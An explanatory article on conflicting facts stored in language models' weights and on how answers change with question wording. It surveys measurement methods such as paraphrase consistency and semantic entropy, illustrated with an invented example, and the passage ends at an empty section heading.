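# Conflicting facts in a language model's parameters and answers that change with the wording

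## What it means for a model to hold conflicting facts

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It learns language and many facts from a very large body of human writing. The people who wrote those texts often disagreed, and a model trained on them may give one answer to a factual question and an incompatible answer when the question is reworded.

Suppose an invented man, Niels Cavalli, attended exactly one university. A model's training texts mention his education 100 times, with Arden as his university in 60 of those mentions and Belmar in the other 40. When one user types "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", the model completes the sentence with Arden. When another asks where Cavalli took his degree, the model answers Belmar. The name and the unfinished sentence come from *Where Knowledge Collides* by Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), who trained language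 models on made-up biographies that contradicted one another. Arden, Belmar and the 60/40 split are invented for this example.

It matters that Cavalli attended only one university, because many apparent disagreements between texts are not real conflicts. A person may study at two universities, a sentence that was true in 2015 may be false now, and two people may share a name. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for George Washington's occupation and finds both a president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. The 100 mentions of Cavalli all refer to the same man, who attended one university, so at least 40 of them are wrong.

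Training texts contain many contradictions that can't be resolved in this way. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradicting passages. The system flagged 44 facts, and a manual check confirmed 23 of them. This implies that about 3.3% of Wikipedia facts contradict another Wikipedia fact (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%), and the true share is probably higher because the search can miss contradictions. In a typical case, Wikipedia says that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the ducal title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. Wikipedia is also among the more carefully edited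 sources a model learns from, and the rate looks worse on the open web. Liu and Roth cite a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring back conflicting evidence.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one word at a time. (The units are actually tokens, which may be words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The network computes a probability for every word that could come next, given the text so far. The software around the network picks one word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. After "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", for example, "Arden" might have a probability of about 0.6 and "Belmar" about 0.4, with the tiny remainder spread over all other words.

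These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. The training program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so each mention of Arden makes Belmar slightly less probable, and vice versa. The procedure doesn't check whether two passages can both be true.

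One would therefore expect a model to spread probability over several answers when its training texts give several versions of a fact, and to put nearly all of it on one answer when the texts agree. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this expectation. We would have to measure the shares in Cavalli's case to know whether they are close to 60 and 40, since the number of mentions is only one of the things that affect them.

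A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, also called parameters, without being given a document. The word "knowledge" is used loosely here, since it includes falsehoods. If the weights yield both Arden and Belmar, both count as parametric knowledge, although one is false.

Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible next words, the software can either always take the most likely one or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If Arden has a probability of 0.6 and Belmar 0.4, always taking the most likely word yields Arden every time, just as it would if Arden's probability were 0.99, so you can't tell from the answers how much probability Belmar has. Random drawing yields Belmar four times in ten, so if the identical question is asked twice, the chance of getting two different answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

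Rewording a question changes the text from which the network computes the probabilities. Suppose that one wording gives Arden a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45. The shift is small, but if the model always picks the most likely word, its answer changes from Arden to Belmar. A user who sees only the answers cannot distinguish this model from one that is nearly certain of Arden under one wording and nearly certain of Belmar under the other.

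### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The usual terms come from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose categories many later papers use. The survey sorts conflicts by the location of the conflicting claims, which can be the model's weights (its "memory") or the text available to it when it answers (its "context"). The context includes the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents retrieved by a search.

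A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between a model's weights and the text in its prompt. For example, a user might paste in an article saying that Cavalli went to Belmar when the weights make Arden the more likely answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which the prompt first states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The paper also points out that neither source should always determine the answer. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final should accept a user's statement that Spain beat Argentina in it, but should not accept a falsehood planted in the prompt.

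Inter-context conflict is the survey's term for a contradiction between the supplied texts, as when a search returns one biography that names Arden and another that names Belmar. Current models handle such conflicts poorly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven models, tested on 5,781 examples, consistently leaned towards whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt.

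Intra-memory conflict can occur without any document. Xu and colleagues define it as a model generating differing responses to similar inputs, and in the preprint of their survey they specify that the inputs have the same meaning but differ in form. The Cavalli case is a conflict of this kind. In the other two kinds, a user who supplied the documents can reread them to see at least one side of the conflict, but both sides of an intra-memory conflict are in the model's weights, so there is no passage to reread.

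The boundaries between these types of conflict are less firm in practice. A system that searches the web before it answers may turn an intra-memory conflict into a context-memory conflict by fetching one biography of Cavalli. A model that gives two different answers from memory may also respond to that biography differently from a model that gives one answer consistently. Marjanović and colleagues built their dataset to study this interaction.

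### A symptom and its presumed cause

The definition that Xu and colleagues give describes a symptom, namely that the answers change. Their account of where the symptom comes from names a cause, contradictory training texts. In the published survey they write only that the variation "may stem from" inconsistencies in the training data. The preprint is firmer and attributes it to conflicting knowledge in the weights, which it traces in turn to inconsistent training data. Either way the term has come to carry both ideas, and later papers have pulled them apart without much comment:

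- *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the category by the symptom alone, as divergent answers to differently phrased queries with the same intent.
- Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines it by the cause, as conflict due to contradicting representations of a fact in the training data.
- *Task Matters* (2025) has "inconsistent parametric beliefs", which is neither symptom nor cause but an inner state, and a contentious one.
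- Pham and colleagues use two definitions in one paper, inconsistent information encoded in the model and differing responses to similar inputs, and credit both to the same survey.

The distinction matters because the model's answers could still change even if all 100 authors had agreed on Arden. Xu and colleagues list two further sources of changing answers, random sampling and knowledge editing, which alters a trained model's weights to replace a single fact. An edit may change the answer to one question but not to its paraphrase, even when the training texts contain no contradiction. Xu and colleagues also describe models that rely on superficial associations between words, so that the form of a question affects the answer.

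Conversely, a model can hold conflicting facts and still give the same answer every time. This happens if the texts remain divided 60 to 40 between Arden and Belmar, the weights reproduce that division under every wording, and the software always picks the most likely word. Every user then gets Arden, although Belmar has a probability of 0.4 each time. A test that looked only for changing answers would miss the conflict.

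A better definition is that an intra-memory conflict exists when a model has learned incompatible claims about the same matter in training and both are recoverable from its weights. Under this definition, changing answers are evidence of a conflict but may have other explanations, and a model whose answer stays the same may still have a conflict. Such a conflict is harder to establish than a change of answer, because anyone can reword a question but few outsiders can search the texts on which a commercial model trained. To find facts on which the training texts were likely to conflict, Marjanović and colleagues had to use indirect measures: how often editors had changed an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often editors of controversial Wikipedia articles had undone one another's changes.

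### Knowledge taken over from people who disagree

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for coming to know something by being told it, which is how people know most of what they know about distant places or past events. A model trained on text learns nearly everything in a comparable way, though it is disputed whether "testimony" is the right word for what the model passes on. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that talking machines challenge theories built around human speakers.

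When a model answers a question without reasoning through it first, it has probably not weighed the evidence. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the model more likely gives the answer found in human texts, which training has made more probable. If so, the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the reports behind it, and in Cavalli's case those reports conflict.

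A person with the same 100 mentions could look up who wrote them and when. She might find that 59 of the 60 mentions of Arden copy a single careless obituary, while the 40 mentions of Belmar trace back to people who knew him. Training discards most of the information she would need to do this. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accepts that a model can retain particular names and sources, but argues that training on text provides no general link between a claim and the record it came from, and no general way to check that record now.

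The person who reads the answer has even less to go on, because "Niels Cavalli studied at Arden" is the same sentence whether 100 out of 100 authors agreed on it or 60 did. Seeing the probabilities would not settle whether the authors disagreed, because, as Marjanović and colleagues note, a lack of information and the presence of competing information can both spread probability over several answers. A model whose training data mentioned Cavalli only once, in passing, might divide its probability among universities much as this one does.

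### Four views of the model's attitude

If the conflict is real and both claims can be recovered from the weights, there are three ways to interpret the model's attitude toward them, and a fourth view on which it has no attitude toward them.

On one interpretation, the model believes one of the two claims, for example that Cavalli studied at Arden. When it answers "Belmar", it fails to express that belief, as a person might misspeak when surprised by a question.

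Another reading is that the model suspends judgement, meaning it has a settled neutral attitude to the question and hasn't just failed to consider it. If so, whichever university it names is closer to a forced guess than to a statement of opinion.

The model may instead hold fragmented beliefs, which are divided into internally consistent parts that guide it in different circumstances. It would then believe the answer is Arden when the wording calls up one part and Belmar when the wording calls up another, and both answers would be sincere.

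The remaining view is that the model has no beliefs on the matter, so there is no belief for the three readings to describe. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or other intentional states (mental states that are about something), but holds that their outputs still function as claims to knowledge and can be criticized as such.

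## Measuring whether answers change with the wording

Each of these four views explains a pattern of answers, so we need to know the pattern before we can choose between them. In the usual test, the tester writes several wordings of one question, checks that they mean the same thing, chooses how to get answers from the model, decides when two answers count as the same, and computes a score. A mistake at any step can make a model look more or less consistent than it is.

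### Writing the questions

People can write the rewordings by hand. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 such rewordings of reasoning problems and had people check all of them. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, translated prompts through a series of very different languages and back into English, which changes the phrasing but should preserve the meaning. Many recent studies instead ask a language model for paraphrases.

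A model asked to paraphrase a question may copy it too closely or change its meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept the meaning 98.7% of the time, but only about 5% of its paraphrases scored as highly varied. The older Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time, but 74% of its paraphrases scored as highly varied. Near copies are a weak test of consistency, and a paraphrase that changes the meaning may have a different correct answer. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7 both to reword questions and to answer them, warns that a model may have an advantage on questions in its own style.

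*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) sensibly counts paraphrases as equivalent only if they have the same truth conditions and add no sub-questions. Ordinary rewordings often fail this standard. For example, "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and "Where did Niels Cavalli take his degree?" have the same answer only because Cavalli attended one university and graduated from it.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases automatically in two ways. One language model judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. Another, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, checked that each question implied the other. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. So for up to about one pair in twelve, the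 answer may have changed because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning, although stricter checks left the study's conclusions unchanged.

### Drawing answers and matching them

Two invented models illustrate the remaining steps. A tester asks both models the question about Cavalli in five wordings, and the table gives their probabilities of Arden and Belmar for each wording.

| Wording | Model A (Arden / Belmar) | Model B (Arden / Belmar) |
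|---|---|---|
| Niels Cavalli studies at University of … | 60% / 40% | 100% / 0% |
| Which university did Niels Cavalli attend? | 60% / 40% | 100% / 0% |
| Name the university where Niels Cavalli was a student. | 60% / 40% | 100% / 0% |
| Where did Niels Cavalli take his degree? | 60% / 40% | 0% / 100% |
| Niels Cavalli's alma mater is … | 60% / 40% | 0% / 100% |

If the tester takes the most likely answer each time, Model A always answers Arden, so the test misses its conflict, while Model B switches to Belmar on the last two wordings. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic answers of this kind so that any change could only come from the wording.

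Random drawing reveals Model A's conflict, but one draw per wording isn't enough to show that the wording has no effect on Model A. Two draws from Model A differ 48% of the time, so on average 5.2 of the 10 pairs of wordings would agree, compared with 4 of 10 for Model B. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses one response per paraphrase to estimate uncertainty from phrasing. If the responses are drawn at random, that estimate includes variation that would appear even if the tester repeated a single wording.

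Asking each wording several times shows how much the answers vary from random sampling alone. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measures this variation and subtracts it before attributing a change to anything else. That study varied the documents available to the model, not the wording, but the same correction works for wording.

The tester must also decide which answers match. A program that compares answers letter by letter treats "Arden" and "the University of Arden" as different. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) acknowledges that its own string-based measure may overstate the spread of answers for this reason. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. Rigid matching and scoring by the probabilities of fixed answers often failed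 to credit correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

Faghih and colleagues avoid string matching on factual questions by labelling each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. However, these labels do not distinguish one wrong answer from another. If Cavalli had gone to a third university, Arden and Belmar would both be incorrect, and Model B would count as perfectly consistent.

### Paraphrase consistency

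Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent wordings to which a model gives the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. If the tester takes each model's most likely answer to each wording, Model A's answers match on all ten pairs, and it scores 1. Model B answers Arden to three wordings and Belmar to two. Its answers match on three Arden pairs and one Belmar pair, so it scores 4/10, or 0.4.

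Other scores rate Model B very differently. Faghih and colleagues count the questions whose wordings get at least two different labels, and Model B fails that test if either university is correct. They also count the questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the majority label. Model B passes this second test if the original is one of its three Arden wordings and fails otherwise. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a failure when any paraphrase gets a different answer from the original. On a 500-question subset, this rate correlated closely with the pairwise measure (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order. The choice of score may therefore matter little for ranking models, but one can't compare percentages from studies that used different scores.

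Srikanth and colleagues measure consistency as the probability that a model is either right on both of two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, this probability is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems. Accuracy can't replace measures of consistency, because models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. For example, a model with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it gets every wording wrong on one problem in five and every wording right on the rest. It scores 0.68 if it gets one wording in five wrong on every problem.

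Scores based on the most likely answer can be misleadingly high or low. A model that gives Arden a probability of 51% under every wording scores 1 despite the near-even split, while one that moves only from 55% to 45% between two wordings scores 0. To tell these cases apart, one has to measure the spread of the probabilities.

### Semantic entropy and its two parts

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, ignoring differences of phrasing. The idea comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the calculation: draw several answers to one question, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Arden" and "He went to Arden" go together. The entropy is

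H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) estimates p(c) by counting the answers in each group. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. A single certain answer gives 0 bits and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. A 60/40 split gives 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits, so it is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss.

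If the tester pools the answers to several wordings, having asked each equally often, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer given wording) + I(answer; wording).

H(answer given wording) is the entropy of the answers to a single wording, averaged over wordings. The mutual information, I(answer; wording), is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer, so it measures how much the distribution of answers differs between wordings.

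Model A's answers split 60/40 within every wording, so the average spread within wordings is 0.971 bits. Its pooled answers also split 60/40, so the total spread is 0.971 bits too, and none of it comes from differences between wordings. Model B always gives the same answer to a given wording, so its spread within wordings is zero. Arden makes up 60% of its pooled answers, so its total is also 0.971 bits, all of it from differences between wordings. For the model that moved between 55% and 45%, the total is 1 bit, with 0.993 within wordings and 0.007 between them.

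Model B always gives two people the same answer if they use the same words, but may give them different answers if they phrase the question differently. When Model A's answers are drawn at random, the phrasing makes no difference, and two people may get different answers to the identical question.

Researchers on uncertainty usually call one of the two parts epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) and the other aleatoric (due to chance), but they don't agree on which is which. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, call the spread between paraphrases epistemic. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which compares clarified versions of a question, uses "epistemic" for the spread within each version. A model with Model B's pattern would have no epistemic uncertainty by that definition. According to *Fine-Grained Uncertainty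 Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), the mutual information is epistemic when it reflects disagreement between several models, and aleatoric when it reflects disagreement between interpretations of the question. The terms "within wordings" and "between wordings" are less ambiguous.

Small samples distort the split. Suppose the tester draws only two answers per wording from Model A. The two answers match 52% of the time, which gives an estimated spread of 0 bits for that wording, and differ 48% of the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.48 bits, about half the true figure, and most of the missing half is wrongly attributed to the wording.

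Cox and colleagues, who split variance instead of entropy, deal with this by comparing their results with a baseline. For a model whose answers don't depend on wording, the share of variance between wordings is about 1/n when there are n answers per wording. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the baseline is 16.7%. On one set of trivia questions, the share was 34.0% for the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B and 38.0% for the version further trained for chat. On a second set, the figures were 25.5% and 32.1%. The chat version was more sensitive to wording in every comparison, which suggests that training after the initial training on text can increase this sensitivity, though this is one pair of small models from 2023.

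Neither part of the entropy measures whether a model's answers depend on the question. A program that replies "Arden" to everything has zero entropy and perfect consistency. Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a third component to their own variance-based version, the variation between questions with different meanings, which should be large. In the five LLaMA and Gemma models they tested, larger models usually had a larger share of their variation in this component, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

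### ParaRel and training for consistency

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, an early benchmark for the consistency of factual answers, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the maker of a product. The model completes paraphrases such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" by choosing from a list of possible answers. Elazar and colleagues computed paraphrase consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer.

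The most consistent model, Google's BERT-large, gave the same answer on 61.1% of pairs, and the least consistent did so on 49.8%. BERT-large's consistency was 92% on capital cities but only 44% on ownership. It got 48.1% of facts right under a standard wording, and 29.5% right under every wording. These were small models from 2018 and 2019, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

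Two of the findings have held up better. A rule that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate, so a method can score high on consistency while ignoring the subject of the question. RoBERTa was trained on more varied texts than BERT but was less consistent. Elazar and colleagues hypothesized that the additional texts had caused it to lose some of the facts from Wikipedia, or had contradicted them.

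They also tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. For each pair of patterns about one fact, they measured the difference between the model's two probability distributions over the possible answers, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. They trained BERT-base this way on only three relations, while continuing its usual training on filling in blanks. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the blank-filling training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

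The consistency score can rise after such training even if the conflict remains. The penalty is zero whenever the answer distributions match across wordings, as Model A's do at 60/40. The training could therefore turn Model B into Model A, raising its consistency score from 0.4 to 1 while its total entropy stayed at 0.971 bits.

Yu and colleagues found a different side effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. In a test with up to eight rewordings per question, the share of questions the model got right under all of them rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. But the share it got right under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%, so for some questions the model no longer gave the right answer under any tested wording.

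### The effects of scale and retrieval

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) cleaned up ParaRel and used it to test larger models. Some facts that were supposed to have one answer had two. For example, ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, a games console. Removing such duplicates left 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

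Consistency rose slowly with size, from 0.67 for the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights to 0.71 for the one with 65 billion, or roughly one percentage point per doubling. Retrieval helped more. Atlas, which looks up passages from Wikipedia before it answers, scored 0.74 with only 330 million weights. Without the passages it scored 0.60, almost the same as the model it was built from (0.59). The comparison is imperfect because its developers hadn't adapted Atlas to work without retrieval, but it suggests that the passages made the answers more consistent, while answers from the weights alone stayed about as inconsistent as before.

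Some of the remaining inconsistency came from the benchmark. It requires answers to match exactly, so it counts "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as contradictory birthplaces. Its templates also produce clumsy sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and such unidiomatic wording affected the consistency of every model tested.

### Measurements published in 2026

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1, which was among the strongest models tested, gave answers to different wordings that received at least two different labels for 29.7% of questions. The majority label differed from the label for the original wording on 13.9% of questions. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 39.8% and 21.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering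 were more stable, but their answers still varied with the wording.

Average accuracy hides most of the changes in answers between wordings. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's answers to the original wording were exactly as accurate as its majority answers, yet the two differed on 23.1% of questions. A low rate of disagreement can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B received mixed labels on only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions, far fewer than GPT-4.1, but it declined to answer about 95% of the questions.

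Yu and colleagues made the test harder by training a small model to write rewordings that keep the meaning but provoke errors. They tried these on questions that each tested model had answered correctly in the original wording. The table gives the share of those questions that the model got wrong when they were reworded.

| Model and question set | One rewording | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
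| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQuestions | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5, PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5, TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Ordinary users would presumably see fewer errors than this, because their phrasings aren't designed to cause errors. Yu and colleagues also used language models to judge whether the questions were equivalent and whether the answers were correct, so some of the failures may be the judges' mistakes. Even DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, answered incorrectly after a single rewording on 49.8% of the PopQA questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 37.6% for Qwen2.5-3B.

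Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They asked both models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, each 30 times in its original form and 30 times in each of five framings that asked for a particular style of reasoning. They converted the 5,400 answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. The average similarity scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1.

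These scores are weak evidence about conflicting facts. Two vectors with no similarity score 0.5 on the rescaled measure, and two long answers about bird flu can be very similar but contradict each other on one point. Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 answers to each framing before comparing framings, which removes most of the variation within a framing. This may be why GPT-5 scored higher across framings than across repeats of the same question. Model A would look almost perfectly reproducible on such a measure.

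*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found stability, though it studied decisions instead of facts. Two AI judges accepted 262 of 285 rewordings, and the researchers gave each one to four models four times. They detected no reliable change in how often the models showed the behaviour under study. But this is an overall rate, and the figures from Faghih and colleagues show that an overall rate can stay the same while many individual answers change.

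The problem has clearly shrunk, though the amount depends on the measure. On SimpleQA, disagreement between the answer to the original wording and the majority answer fell by about a third from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. On SimpleQuestions, errors after one hostile rewording of a question fell by three-quarters from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the stronger models released since may well be steadier. But both comparisons use the models' answers rather than the probabilities behind them, so a model that had only come to resemble Model A would also have improved. Unlike DYNAMICQA, neither study selected questions on which the training texts were likely to disagree, so the remaining changes in answers may have nothing to do with conflicting sources.

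## Telling conflicting sources from other causes of changing answers

Suppose a tester finds that a model names Arden under three wordings and Belmar under two, as Model B does. Contradictory training texts would explain this, but so would several other causes. The model may be guessing because it never learned where Cavalli studied. The software may be drawing answers at random, or the rewording may have changed the question. The model may have learned the fact in a form that it can recall only under some wordings. A word in the prompt may also make the model more likely to give an answer associated with that word.

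A method for sorting these causes can leave out contradictory sources. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* divides uncertainty into ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and random drawing. It measures each by varying one thing at a time: the wording, the model (five copies with slightly different further training) or the random draw. This method would attribute Model A's changes to random drawing and Model B's to an ambiguous question, even though the question isn't ambiguous. Comparing the five copies wouldn't help much, because they start from the same weights and would probably inherit the same conflict. On factual questions, disagreement between the copies predicted errors no better than chance.

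### Guesses that look like a rival claim

A model that never learned where Cavalli studied may still name a university when asked. Such guesses tend to cluster, which makes them harder to spot than if they were scattered over hundreds of universities. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT got one of these wrong, its answer was more famous than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong answer appeared alongside the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the correct one did. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces came from a short list of cities, and only 13% of them were distinct. The models' average confidence in a wrong answer was 0.765, so the probabilities didn't reveal the errors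 either.

If Arden is a famous university and Belmar is in Cavalli's home town, a model could produce these two answers even if its training data contained nothing about his education. The tester can check this by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names and the same home town. If the model also answers Arden and Belmar for them, its answers about Cavalli probably reflect general patterns in who studies where.

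The most direct check is to search the training texts, which is possible only if the model's developers have published them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact strings in web-scale collections of text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) counted associations in Dolma, the published training texts of the model OLMo-7B. If no text links Cavalli to Belmar, the sources don't conflict. However, an exact search for "Cavalli studied at Belmar" would miss a page that introduces him in one paragraph and says "he took his degree at Belmar" in the next.

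### Random draws and rounding errors

Repeating the same wording can give different answers even when the software always takes the most likely word. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. In fast software, that order depends partly on how many requests are being processed together. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities, which can change the answer when the top two words are almost equally likely.

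*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on probabilities across several models and types of hardware. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Model A's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fall in that range, while Model B's are all 0 or 1. A tester should therefore repeat each wording even with random sampling turned off, preferably sending one request at a time.

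These checks can only show how a split in probability leads to changing answers. If Belmar has a probability of 0.4 under every wording, the checks don't show where the 0.4 came from.

### Questions that change with the wording

Checking that two questions are equivalent is harder when the original is ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* gives the example of Walter Matthau's "first movie", which could mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. A paraphrase may keep only one of these meanings. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), when a language model freely paraphrased ambiguous questions, a small Qwen model's answers looked less uncertain than they did without rewording. The resulting uncertainty score was also worse at identifying ambiguous questions than one based on mechanical changes made without regard to meaning (0.637 against 0.708, where 0.5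 is chance).

Steady answers don't rule out ambiguity either. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models often pick one reading of an underspecified question and answer with apparent confidence. If each wording led the model to a different reading, the result would look just like Model B, even if every source agreed.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends comparing interpretations instead of answers, because answers reflect both the question's ambiguity and the limits of the model's knowledge. In Cavalli's case, the tester could have the model spell out its interpretation of each wording, such as "the university that awarded his first degree", then choose one interpretation and reword only that. If the answers stop changing, ambiguity was probably the cause.

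### Facts that only some wordings reach

Even if all the training texts agree on Arden, a model may produce that answer only when the question resembles the texts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that preceded it in the article. It counted as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in the direction of the source ("Where did this man study?") and two in reverse ("Who studied there?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they did not reason before answering, they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

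Contradictory sources probably don't explain most of these failures. Calderon and colleagues put every question to a language model with access to Google Search and discarded any fact whose question returned several answers, so web sources mostly agree on the remaining facts. The rarity of the fact and the direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the direction of the source and 74% when it was reversed. The reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models in the study when the models could choose from a list of answers.

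Calderon and colleagues also compared questions phrased like the source with more natural rephrasings. In 104 statistical tests, they found no significant effect of phrasing. This is good evidence that average performance doesn't depend much on such rewording, though individual answers can change without changing the average.

Other 2026 results show that answers do change. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to eight rewordings of each PopQA question. The model wrote these itself, and its rewordings tend to stay close to the original. It answered 24.5% of the questions correctly under at least one rewording, but only 9.2% under all of them. Part of this gap is probably luck, since a model that guesses gets up to eight chances to be right. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the paraphrases that caused errors were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so harder sentences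 don't seem to be the reason. Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings lead to different retrieval paths inside the model, even when the weights contain the answer.

Neither study's scores show which wrong answer replaced the right one, though that detail would be the most useful here. A model that replaces Arden with a different university each time is more likely to be failing to recall the fact, while one that always switches to Belmar may have learned a conflicting claim.

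A hint can help to separate failed recall from ignorance. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But the hint also gives away information, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

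To control for this, Sok and colleagues also tried an incorrect start that fit the same type of answer and had a similar initial probability. Either start usually changed the answer, so a change after a hint doesn't show that the model knew the fact. But the four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. To adapt the test to conflicts, one could compare the starts of "Arden" and "Belmar" with that of a third university. A model that had learned both claims should continue both starts more confidently than the third. With margins this small, the result for Cavalli alone would be weak evidence, and one would need to test hundreds of such facts.

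A model can also get worse at recalling facts it still stores. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training cut a model's score on open-ended trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

### Accepting two answers while producing one

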